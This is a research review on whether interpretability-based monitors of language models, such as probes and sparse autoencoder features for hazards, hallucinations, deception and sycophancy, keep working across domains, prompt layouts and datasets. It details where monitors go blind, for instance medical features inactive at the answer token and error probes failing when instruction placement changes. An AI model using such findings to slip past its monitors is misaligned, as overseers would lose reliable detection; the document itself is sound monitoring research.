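A monitor's success can depend on which tokens it reads. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added multiple-choice instructions to 60 triage cases without changing the clinical text, and tracked three medical SAE features in each of three models. The features nearly always peaked within the patient's story, but at the last token before a multiple-choice answer they were inactive in all 60 cases in every model.

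Activity at that token came largely from the answer format. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the choice of letter, counting both positive and negative influence, and the medical features accounted for none.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes activations in words, to the larger Gemma model. Its descriptions of the last token all had the multiple-choice instructions as their main subject and medicine as a secondary one, so some medical information remained. But a monitor that checked only the three medical features at that token would have found nothing.

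Their probes for emergencies, which read SAE features, also did worse on the last token than on the story:

| AUROC for emergencies (multiple choice / free text) | Patient's story | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The fall also occurs with free-text answers, so the multiple-choice format can't be its only cause. The method may explain part of the fall. For the story, each probe used each feature's highest value over many tokens, but at the end it used the values from a single token. Qwen's SAE also reconstructs activations with an error of about 34%, so the near-chance results for Qwen may mean that the SAE lost the information about urgency, even if the model still had it.

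The two formats agree closely partly because these models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the patient's story can't change the activations on the story. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this. Engineers could use this property by having a monitor read the patient's message before any formatting instructions appear. Applications that put their instructions first, as many do, lose this protection.

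A probe can detect that a case is urgent without predicting whether the model will handle it correctly. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced multiple choice with free text, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 55% to 72% and the larger one's fell from 82% to 72%. In 14 cases, the smaller model was right in free text, but in multiple choice it recommended seeing a doctor in the next few weeks when the patient needed to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. The urgency probe performed about equally well in both formats, so it could not have explained the difference in accuracy.

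They tried to predict such changes with another probe on the smaller Gemma. It read the last token of a multiple-choice prompt and predicted whether the model would switch between a right and a wrong answer if they changed the prompt. In the late layers its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80, both when they changed the prompt to free text and when they changed the description of the patient from conversational to structured.

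They then moved the formatting instructions to the start of the prompt. Prediction improved slightly for the switch to free text, but for the switch to a structured description, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 and was no longer significantly better than chance. The model and the 60 patients were the same throughout, so an error monitor can apparently stop working when the layout changes, even if the subject doesn't.

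Because they had only 60 cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't claim that their results would hold for new patients. They call the SAE features a candidate way to read medical content, and say that a clinical monitor would need calibration on new cases, evidence that it tracks missed emergencies, and a trial before deployment.

### Learning a hospital's paperwork

A monitor can also pick up cues from a hospital's paperwork. Discharge notes contain templates, section headings and dividing lines, some of which may correlate with how sick the patients are. Mu and Chen studied this problem in models that use a discharge note to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. These models aren't safety monitors, but they can also rely on cues that don't describe the patient's condition.

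The dataset contains 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of them from patients who died within the 30 days. Mu and Chen used two small models designed for clinical text, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They trained SAEs on the models' activations and asked a language model to label each feature from the ten passages that activated it most. They ran the labelling three times and listed a feature for removal if the language model classed it every time as a formatting or anonymisation artifact with no connection to mortality.

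They then trained the models to predict deaths while subtracting the listed features from the activations:

new activation = old activation − Σ cⱼdⱼ

The sum runs over the listed features, where cⱼ is the strength of feature j on the current token and dⱼ is the direction the SAE uses to write that feature back into the activation. The method leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. Mu and Chen call it CAST, for Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning.

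The benefits were modest and uneven. In the main results, AUROC rose compared with ordinary training in five of the eight combinations of model, layer and SAE type, and fell slightly in the other three. In the best case for ClinicalBERT, it rose from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artifacts from the text before training raised it almost as much in that case, to 0.855, but lowered it in the three other settings Mu and Chen tried.

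To check that the choice of features mattered, the researchers also removed an equal number of features related to mortality. ClinicalBERT's predictions got worse, whereas removing artifacts had improved them. The features that most strongly raised the predicted risk of death made medical sense, including those for palliative care and worsening lung disease. Features for walking independently lowered that risk.

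These results don't quite show that the models had been relying on shortcuts. A true shortcut helps at the hospital where the model learned it and fails elsewhere. Removing one should therefore lower the score on notes from the same hospital, but here the score usually rose. The models may instead have been overfitting to meaningless details. A test at another hospital would help distinguish these explanations, but all the notes came from one institution. Mu and Chen also warn that some features labelled as artifacts may carry real clinical information.

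Their closest equivalent to an internal monitor was a small classifier trained on the SAE features, with the model and SAE left unchanged. Its AUROC was lower than that of ordinary training in all eight combinations, by as much as 0.08. Such a classifier is easier to inspect than a plain linear probe, because an engineer can see which features it uses and remove those that refer to paperwork. The triage probe of Basu and colleagues, for example, could be using the differences between physicians' and patients' writing, and an engineer couldn't tell this from its weights alone.

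### From triage toward law

A good score on medical data shows that a monitor's error in medicine is low, but that error is only one term in the bound on its error in law. The score also can't show which of several possible cues the monitor has learned. For example, a probe for serious problems and a probe for the vocabulary of medical emergencies may give almost identical scores on a triage dataset. Adding more triage cases of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because their outputs differ mainly on texts that the dataset doesn't contain.

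Tests on medical data can still identify monitors that are unlikely to work in other fields. If a probe trained on physician-written messages failed on real ones, we would have little reason to trust it with contracts. Basu and colleagues have the data for this test, but the result would be imprecise because the data include only 12 real hazards. A probe that caught all 12 could still have a true recall as low as 76%. Metzger and colleagues recommend continuing such checks after deployment, using clinical data that differ from the training data.

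Another useful test would leave whole categories of hazard out of training and then test the probe on them. Basu and colleagues did not separate categories when they split their messages, so the training and test sets usually contained the same kinds of hazard. The probe's score of 0.982 is therefore little evidence of how it would perform on overdoses if its training set contained none.

Privacy may be the most informative category to leave out of the training data. Of the 132 physician-written hazards, 21 concern privacy, which is much closer to a lawyer's work than a heart attack is. If a probe trained only on bodily hazards still ranked these 21 above harmless messages, that would be some evidence that it detects risk more generally. Basu and colleagues have published the physician-written messages and their code, so other researchers could run this test without labelling new cases.

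## Experiments that train a monitor in one domain and test it in another

To test whether monitors transfer, researchers have trained detectors for wrong answers, invented details, deception and sycophancy in one domain and scored them on labelled cases from another. Some detectors performed almost as well in the new domain, while others did little better than guessing. The subject was rarely the only thing that changed, so it is hard to tell how much of each loss came from the change of subject.

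### The transfer matrix

An experiment with several domains produces a table called a transfer matrix. Each row stands for a training domain and each column for a test domain. The cells on the diagonal show how monitors perform in their own domain, and the other cells show how they perform elsewhere. The transfer gap reduces the table to one number:

transfer gap = mean of the diagonal cells − mean of the other cells

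A gap of zero would mean that an imported monitor works as well, on average, as one trained locally.

Each column compares a monitor trained in the test domain with several trained in other domains. The gap is the average advantage of the monitor trained in the test domain, so a domain that is hard for every monitor doesn't inflate it. Such a domain can distort a comparison of one monitor's scores inside and outside its training domain, as the two-coordinate example showed. Because the gap is an average, it can still hide that monitors transfer well between one pair of domains and score below chance on another.

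### Wrong answers in six domains

Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, or state something false or unsupported. They identified these neurons using general-knowledge questions. To test whether such neurons also predict errors in other domains, Vaddi and Vaddi built a transfer matrix for each of five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

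For each question, they measured how much every neuron contributed to the model's computation:

contribution = a × ‖w‖

Here a is the neuron's activity and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector that carries the neuron's output back into the model. This gave at least 322,000 numbers per question. They fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, so each classifier relies on a small set of neurons. They trained one classifier per domain and tested each one in all six domains, which produced 36 scores for each model and 180 in total.

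The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a transfer gap of 0.220. The gap ranged from 0.160 to 0.294 in individual models and didn't shrink steadily as the models got larger. The table shows part of the matrix, averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | Tested on general knowledge | Tested on law | Tested on finance | Tested on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 |
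| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 |

Overall, the classifiers scored 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Guessing scores 0.5, so their margin above chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of about 78%. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28% of a classifier's discriminative power (0.220 ÷ 0.783), which understates it because 0.783 includes the 0.5 that guessing would score.

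Law and science are the exception. In Mistral-7B, one of the models, the legal classifier scored 0.873 on science, not far below the science classifier's 0.929. The science classifier scored 0.845 on law, not far below the legal classifier's 0.862. Without these two cross-domain scores, the average across domains would fall to 0.553.

Classifiers scored well below chance in other pairings of training and test domains. One trained on software flaws scored 0.210 on moral questions in Nemotron-4B, and one trained on law scored 0.256 on moral questions in Phi-3.5. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that some neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. They warn that suppressing such neurons to reduce errors in the first domain could increase them in the second.

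### Different subjects or different tasks?

The matrix contains no medical domain, so it can't show how a medical monitor would perform anywhere. It also changes the task along with the subject:

| Domain | What the model had to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | Free text |
| Law | Identify the holding of a court case | One of five options |
| Finance | Judge the sentiment of a financial phrase | One of three classes |
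| Science | Answer school science questions | One of four options |
| Morality | Make a commonsense moral judgment | One of two classes |
| Software | Decide whether code has a security flaw | One of two classes |

Vaddi and Vaddi counted an answer as a hallucination if it differed from the benchmark's answer. In finance, this means a hallucination is a misjudged tone, and in morality it is a disagreement with the people who labelled the data. Neither is much like an invented court ruling or drug interaction. If a classifier works on trivia but fails on sentiment, the cause may be the different kind of error rather than the change of subject.

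The law–science exception fits this explanation. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects involve structured reasoning, such as applying a rule to facts. But law and science are also the only two domains in which the model chooses from four or five options. A classifier could learn to detect the model's uncertainty between options, which would help in both. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' triage experiments, the answer format dominated the activity measured just before a multiple-choice answer, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously.

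The form of the answer could explain some of the below-chance scores too. If a model says "yes" too often when asked about software flaws, most of its errors there would be yes answers, and a classifier trained on those questions might simply learn to flag yes answers. If the model also says "no" too often on moral questions, most of its errors there would be no answers, and the same classifier would score below chance. Counting how often each model gave each answer would be a simple check.

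Prompts and answer formats affect a model's neurons as well as its outputs. This weakens Vaddi and Vaddi's argument that their evidence goes deeper than comparisons of outputs, which could reflect differences in prompts and formats. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers to the same trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5. Training a classifier on the direct answers and testing it on the step-by-step ones would measure how much a change of format alone reduces its performance.

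The choice of neurons is also only moderately stable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the average overlap between the selected sets was 0.467, on a scale from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). If several neurons carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and discard the rest almost arbitrarily. An ordinary probe that spreads its weight over all of them might transfer better. Failed transfer also doesn't prove that two domains use different neurons, since they could use the same neurons with different weights.

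Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate within a domain by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons seem to be markers of error rather than causes, and a marker can more easily be tied to one dataset.

Individual cells of the matrix are weak evidence. Test sets ranged from 26 to 264 cases. In the smallest set, moral questions for Llama-3.1-8B, the general-knowledge classifier beat the local one, 0.876 to 0.805, probably by chance. Classifiers trained on law and tested on moral questions had an average AUROC of 0.552, but scores ranged from 0.256 in Phi-3.5 to 0.779 in Nemotron-4B.

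Some of the paper's scores are also inconsistent. Llama's own-domain score in finance is 0.890 in the transfer matrix but 0.662 in a separate robustness check. Across all 30 combinations of model and domain, however, the two sets of own-domain scores average 0.783 and 0.793, so the large overall gap is much more reliable than any single score. The gap shows that these classifiers fail when subject, task and format change together, as would happen if a law firm used a hospital's monitor without adapting it, but it doesn't show whether they would fail if only the subject changed.

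### Between medicine and finance

Transfer between medicine and finance looked much better when the questions had the same form. For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 short questions by hand, 100 each on medicine, finance and transport. In one medical question, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a mild headache and needs either aspirin or acetaminophen. Aspirin is wrong because it increases the risk of bleeding. In a financial question, a retired 68-year-old client has to choose between high-yield bonds at 8% and treasury bonds at 4%. Marín labels the third domain "transport regulation", but the example from it is an everyday puzzle about whether someone who wants to wash their car should drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away.

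Marín added either the right or the wrong answer to each question as a single token and recorded the activation at that token. Marín then trained a linear probe on these activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Six models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, gave usable results. At the final layer, probes trained on medicine and tested on finance, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For probes transferred to or from the transport domain, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.74.

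Marín attributes this to a structure based on rules and numbers that the medical and financial questions share. The two examples may share something narrower. In both, the right answer is the cautious option and the wrong one has an obvious attraction, such as offering a higher return or being a standard headache remedy. A probe that detected the cautious option would work in medicine and finance but not on the car wash question.

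This would be mildly encouraging for the law firm, because careful legal advice often has the same pattern. But one person wrote all the questions, so the pattern may partly reflect that person's habits. The probe could also have learned particular words, because it reads the activation of the answer itself. If "drive" is usually the right answer in the transport questions, the probe could do well on them by recognising that word, without learning anything that applies to questions about aspirin.

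The more serious limitation is that Marín supplied the wrong answers, so the probe never had to detect the model's own mistakes. A model may assign a supplied answer a very low probability, and a probe could detect this mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually chosen an answer to which it assigns a high probability, so the mismatch would be weak or absent. Marín did not measure which answer the models preferred before seeing one. The paper also does not establish whether the models reject a wrong answer or merely adjust to the word they received, and it proposes a control with unrelated words to find out.

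The size of the loss is also uncertain. Marín reports nearly perfect AUROC within each domain, but probes trained on all three domains together had a peak accuracy of only 74% to 85% in cross-validation. Each domain has only 200 activations, each with at least 2,048 entries. With so few cases, a linear probe can separate its training data perfectly without learning anything general, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence of general learning unless it was measured on new cases.

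Sadhu and colleagues' direction for rule-breaking, which they fitted on medical data, also ranked cases more accurately in finance than in law. Their experiment and Marín's give some reason to expect a monitor trained on medical data to work better in a bank than in a law firm, but both use short scenarios written for research.

### Changing the dataset and keeping the subject

Probes can also lose much of their accuracy even when the subject stays the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to numerical questions about company filings. About 6,100 questions came from FinQA, a benchmark that often requires several calculation steps over a long excerpt, and 1,138 came from TAT-QA, whose questions are shorter and closer to looking up a figure in a table. Wang used three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes read each model's activations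 while it produced its own answer.

The probes had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79 on the benchmark they were trained on. When probes trained on FinQA were tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, AUROC fell by roughly 0.07 to 0.16. Both benchmarks cover finance and have only numerical answers, so the drop presumably comes from differences in text length, the type of calculation or how people wrote the questions.

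Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16, less than Vaddi and Vaddi's 0.220, but they had less performance to lose. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of one model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or finance. That probe still scored 0.625, because random activations preserve surface features of the text. If 0.625 is the floor, the probes on trained models started only about 0.11 to 0.16 above it, and changing benchmarks removed between about two fifths and all of that margin. This comparison is rough, since the random-weight test used one model and 800 FinQA questions.

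When tested in a new domain, the probes typically did worse than signals that need no training. One such signal is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Another comes from showing the model its answer and asking whether it is true or false. A law firm with no labelled cases could use either signal if it can see the model's probabilities. A probe trained in another domain would be worth installing only if it did better than these signals.

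These signals are weakest for errors the model makes confidently. Wang called an answer confident if the model repeated it in eight further attempts. Between 15% and 23% of the confident FinQA answers were wrong. On these confident answers, the best untrained signal had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for a probe trained on FinQA. A probe can therefore help detect confident errors, but Wang concludes that it needs retraining for each new task.

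Wang's study also shows how a transfer gap can look too large. Many TAT-QA questions concern the same document. If some of them are in the training data and others are in the test data, the probe scores higher on TAT-QA than it should, by up to 0.03 AUROC in Wang's measurements. It doesn't have this advantage in a new domain, so the drop in its score looks like a failure of transfer. Wang avoided the problem by putting all questions about a document in either the training data or the test data.

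Performance drops much less when only the medical specialty changes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests probes that detect whether medical statements are true. Probes trained on textbook-style statements from seven specialties lost an average of 0.031 in AUROC on eight others. Some specialties were harder than others, with average scores ranging from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, a spread nearly five times the loss from transfer.

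The probes also did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones, which is some evidence against the idea that models form clean directions only for things that often appear together in their training data. The small drop in performance across specialties is encouraging for using a triage monitor on an unfamiliar category of hazard, although detecting whether a statement is true is different from detecting whether a situation is safe.

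The result was even better on news summaries. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a model an article followed by a summary written by another system. Their probe used the activation at the summary's final full stop to predict whether the last sentence contained a detail that the article didn't support. One dataset used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the other used articles from the BBC.

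Within each dataset, the probe had an F1 score of at least 0.97. F1 combines precision P and recall R at a given threshold:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The probe lost very little performance when O'Neill and colleagues moved it from one dataset to the other without adjusting it, so both its ranking and its threshold evidently transferred. The score of a baseline that measured how many of a summary's words and phrases were missing from the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

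However, both datasets are news, and the same language model wrote the false sentences in both, following the same instructions. The probe may partly be detecting how that model writes when it invents a detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could make the probe look better than it is. They also built a harder dataset of short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. A probe trained and tested on those stories reached only 0.75.

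The probe seems to respond partly to repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, passages with repeated phrases, quotations or formulaic language scored lowest. Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations made the model's summaries less repetitive but more often false, and subtracting it made them very repetitive. A score that distinguishes new from repeated material could help check summaries of contracts as well as patient notes. It would not reveal that a client has missed a filing deadline, because the answer may not contradict anything in the client's message.

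F1 is a poor measure of transfer when base rates differ. *HalluScan* (2026) set thresholds for six hallucination detectors in one domain and applied them in others. In its science data, 93% of the models' answers were hallucinations, compared with 2.5% in its commonsense data. Thresholds set in domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar domains but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. Flagging every commonsense answer would give an F1 of about 0.05, with 2.5% precision and 100% recall. The score of 0.06 therefore shows that the transferred thresholds flag far too many answers, but it is almost no evidence about whether the detectors still rank answers correctly.

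### Supplied text and the model's own mistakes

The studies with small losses and those with large ones also differ in who wrote the text being checked. Marín supplied the models with finished answers, and O'Neill and colleagues supplied finished summaries. Researchers call such text off-policy because the monitored model did not write it. Wang had the models answer questions themselves, as did Vaddi and Vaddi, so their detectors had to find the models' own errors.

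This may be why transfer looks easier in the studies with supplied text. False sentences written for a study may share a style in every domain, whereas a model's own mistakes in law may have little in common with its mistakes in trivia. But the studies with supplied text also used a more uniform format, so they can't show which difference matters more. Marín's results for transport show that supplied text doesn't guarantee good transfer.

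If a hospital's engineers train an error monitor on wrong answers written by physicians, it may fail on the model's own wrong answers, even in medicine. Moving the monitor to law would also change the subject matter. An experiment could measure the two effects separately by testing the same monitor on human-written and model-generated errors in both medicine and law. A hazard monitor that reads only the user's message isn't affected by who wrote the answer, though invented training messages can still differ from real ones.

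### Training monitors to transfer

If probes fail because they rely on cues specific to one dataset, limiting those cues might help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a few directions in a model's activations that track a behaviour in general. They had Llama-3.2-3B play various characters, including deceptive ones such as a spin doctor and honest ones such as a whistleblower, and answer the same questions in each role. They then averaged the activations over each character's answers.

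They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The leading direction clearly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. They repeated the process for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

To train a probe on an actual dataset, Mahadik and Skapars kept only each activation's position along the first three directions, so the probe had three weights to fit instead of 3,072. They compared this method with ordinary probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. AUROC rose for most pairs of different training and test datasets, especially where the ordinary probes had transferred badly. It fell in some cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset, which is expected because the method discards cues that are useful only in that dataset.

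The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but badly between them. Even a single behaviour such as sycophancy may therefore need more than one monitor. Persona directions improved transfer between the groups. Directions built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters together also improved transfer between deception and sycophancy.

These results are preliminary. The five sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 cases each, and the datasets differ in format and type of behaviour, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of moving from one professional subject to another. A hospital might try the same approach with characters who overlook danger and characters who notice it, but Mahadik and Skapars caution that it is unclear how to find suitable directions for other risks, such as hallucination.

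Monitors that read text have a different advantage, because users can tell them in words what to look for. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned language models to classify text in one domain and then gave them a new question about another. When the training data came from a closely related domain, the models gained 75% of the improvement that training in the target domain would have given. The 75% is a share of the improvement over an untrained monitor, so it isn't comparable with the share of AUROC that a probe keeps.

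Training on less similar data generally helped less. When Martin and Roger had some examples from the target domain, adding related ones improved the monitor, even at a ratio of 14 to 1. A firm with a few hundred labelled legal cases might therefore benefit from adding the hospital's data, at least for a monitor that reads text.

Fine-tuning could also make the monitors ignore their instructions. Some kept applying the question from training after the prompt changed, and others flagged more kinds of harm than the prompt specified. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults. A probe can't receive new instructions, so the firm would have to retrain it or change its weights by hand.

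### How the experiments compare

The losses below are in AUROC unless the table lists another metric. They come from different models and kinds of error, so a smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean a better monitor. The loss for Marín's study is accurate only if the nearly perfect scores within each domain are correct.

| Study | Source | Target | Format held fixed? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* | Seven medical specialties | Eight other specialties | Yes | 0.031 |
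| O'Neill and colleagues | One news dataset | Another news dataset | Mostly | Very small, in F1 |
| Marín | Medicine or finance | The other of the two | Mostly | About 0.04–0.20 |
| Marín | Transport, or medicine or finance | Medicine or finance, or transport | Mostly | About 0.26–0.48 |
| Wang | One financial benchmark | Another financial benchmark | Partly: numerical answers, but different lengths and tasks | 0.07–0.16 |
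| Vaddi and Vaddi | Each of six domains | The other five | No | 0.220 on average |
| *HalluScan* | Domains with many hallucinations | Commonsense questions | No | F1 of 0.06, mainly because of base rates |
| Mahadik and Skapars | Deception or sycophancy datasets | Other such datasets | No | Varies; persona directions reduced it for most pairs |
| Martin and Roger (text-reading monitor) | A related classification task | A new classification task | No | 25% of the gain from training in the target domain |

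## Whether sparse autoencoder features keep their meaning across domains

The detectors in these experiments learned from labelled cases in one domain, so they could have picked up cues that work only there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without such labels, usually from very varied text, so a hospital and a law firm could use the same SAE. If it had a feature for a serious matter that someone has overlooked, and that feature meant the same thing in medicine and law, a monitor built on it could work in both.

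*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024, reissued as a preprint in 2026) gave this hope early encouragement. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the activations of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet as it processed text. Some features also responded to images of the same things, although the training data contained no images. Other features seemed relevant to safety, including ones for sycophancy and errors in code. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features, and later research supports their caution.

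### How a feature gets its label

Researchers usually name a feature from passages that activate it, as Mu and Chen did with hospital notes. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a separate paper from O'Neill's study of news summaries, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained an SAE on medical text, labelled its features this way and tested how well the labels fit. For each feature, they took 40 passages that activated it to varying degrees, marked the most active tokens and asked a language model to describe what the feature responds to. They then gave a language model only this description and asked it to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the feature. The F1 score of these predictions measures how well the label fits.

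The passages used to score the feature labels all came from the same medical collection, so a high score shows only that a label fits medical text. The "lapse feature" has an F1 of 0.97, but both of its published examples concern a prolapsed organ, so a labeller could reasonably have called it "organ prolapse" instead. That label might also have scored well on medical text, but it would be wrong if the feature fired on a lapsed policy in an insurance dispute.

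Kantamneni and colleagues found several labels that didn't match what a feature did on a particular dataset. A language model had labelled one feature "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature identified Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989. Perhaps the passages used to write the label mentioned many Italian scientists. Another feature, labelled as strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782. It may have tracked an accidental property of the headlines.

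A label can also be accurate on English text but too broad. The feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. A narrower label, "the English phrase 'living room'", would have been more accurate, but nobody looking only at English text could have known this.

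If a hospital's monitor is used on legal text, its "urgent deadline" feature might activate on routine court dates, or it might activate only on treatment deadlines and fail to activate when a client's claim is about to expire.

### Measuring how well an SAE fits new text

A firm can first check whether the SAE describes its text at all, using two standard measures that don't require any hazard labels. One is explained variance:

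explained variance = 1 − Var(x − x̂) ÷ Var(x)

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. Var is the sum of the variances of all the entries in the list. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The other measure is loss recovered, which tests whether the model can still predict text from the reconstruction:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) ÷ (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. L_SAE is the loss after researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss after they replace it with zeros.

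Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing an activation with zeros does so much damage. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activation, 2.5 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then 95%, yet with the reconstruction the model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

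An SAE can score well on explained variance but lose the information a monitor needs. If the difference between hazardous and harmless cases accounts for 1% of the variance, an SAE could lose it completely and still explain 80% or more. A low score on legal text would nonetheless be a warning sign.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured how well two general SAEs fit more specialised text. They trained one themselves, using Qwen-2.5-7B's activations on educational web pages. The other, from the public Llama Scope collection, takes activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

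| Explained variance | Qwen SAE | Llama Scope SAE |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

The debates come from a collection of legal text and are the closest of these texts to a law firm's documents. Both SAEs fit them almost as well as ordinary web pages. Both fit chemistry text considerably worse, but only one fits Russian very poorly. Neither subject nor language alone predicts the fit, so a firm would have to measure its own SAE on its own documents.

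### One concept in five datasets

A good fit doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* using "answerability", which means whether a model can answer a question from what it has been given or already knows. A monitor for fabricated answers could use an answerability feature, because a model that tries to answer an unanswerable question is likely to invent something.

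They used public SAEs with about 131,000 features for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, to find the individual features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They turned each of these features into a very simple classifier with its own slope and constant. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the full activations, then tested the single-feature classifiers and the probes on four other datasets. The results below are for layer 31, the later of the two layers they studied.

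| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (used for training) | The passage doesn't contain the answer | Accuracy of about 0.8 for the best features and 0.9 for the probe |
| IDK | A very short passage omits the detail | A few features matched the probe |
| BoolQ | The passage doesn't settle a yes-or-no question | Features did badly |
| Equations | A variable has no stated value | Several features and the probe did well |
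| Celebrities | The question asks the age of someone with an invented name | Some features did well, but the probe did badly |

Features didn't always transfer better to datasets that looked more similar. BoolQ resembles SQuAD in that both pair a passage with a question, yet the features transferred better to equations than to BoolQ. The kind of missing information may matter more than the subject. In both SQuAD and the equations, the text lacks something needed for the answer, whereas the celebrity questions depend on whether the model has information about the person. This doesn't explain the weaker transfer to BoolQ, although Heindrich and colleagues suspect that BoolQ's data are of lower quality.

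Heindrich and colleagues slightly reworded the SQuAD instructions in five ways, and both the features and the probe remained accurate. The probe was much more sensitive to its training examples. When they retrained it on ten different samples of SQuAD questions, its accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

On the celebrity questions, features and probes at layer 20 generally did very badly, and only one of the top features did better than chance. But when the researchers searched for features using the celebrity questions themselves, they found good ones at the same layer that the search on SQuAD had missed. Every dataset had at least one feature with over 80% accuracy. These were often different from the features that worked on SQuAD, as would happen if a general concept had split into narrower ones.

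Classifiers that combined up to five features did better on SQuAD but no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. The law firm would also have to choose its feature in advance. Some features beat the probe on celebrities, but an engineer with only SQuAD labels couldn't have known which ones. The best feature on SQuAD did transfer well in these tests, but when the researchers selected features on BoolQ, performance on the others was often much worse.

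### Features against ordinary probes

SAE features would still be useful if they usually transferred better than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues ran eight tests on text that differed from the training text. In three, they changed the language. In three more, they changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used unusually difficult examples of grammar and logical inference. Classifiers built on SAE features often did worse than probes on the full activations, and did worse on average.

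Irrelevant features explained only a small part of the drop. On two of the tasks, removing the less relevant features raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen when the text changed. The remaining features often failed on the new text, as the living room feature did.

An SAE might also help if the firm had very few labelled cases, since a classifier that chooses among ready-made features has less to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 datasets with between 2 and 1,024 training examples. On average, adding SAE classifiers to the available methods didn't improve the results at any training-set size.

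Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion from classifiers for toxic messages. They added up each feature's activity over the whole text and recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise. Classifiers trained on these ones and zeros had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on the full activations.

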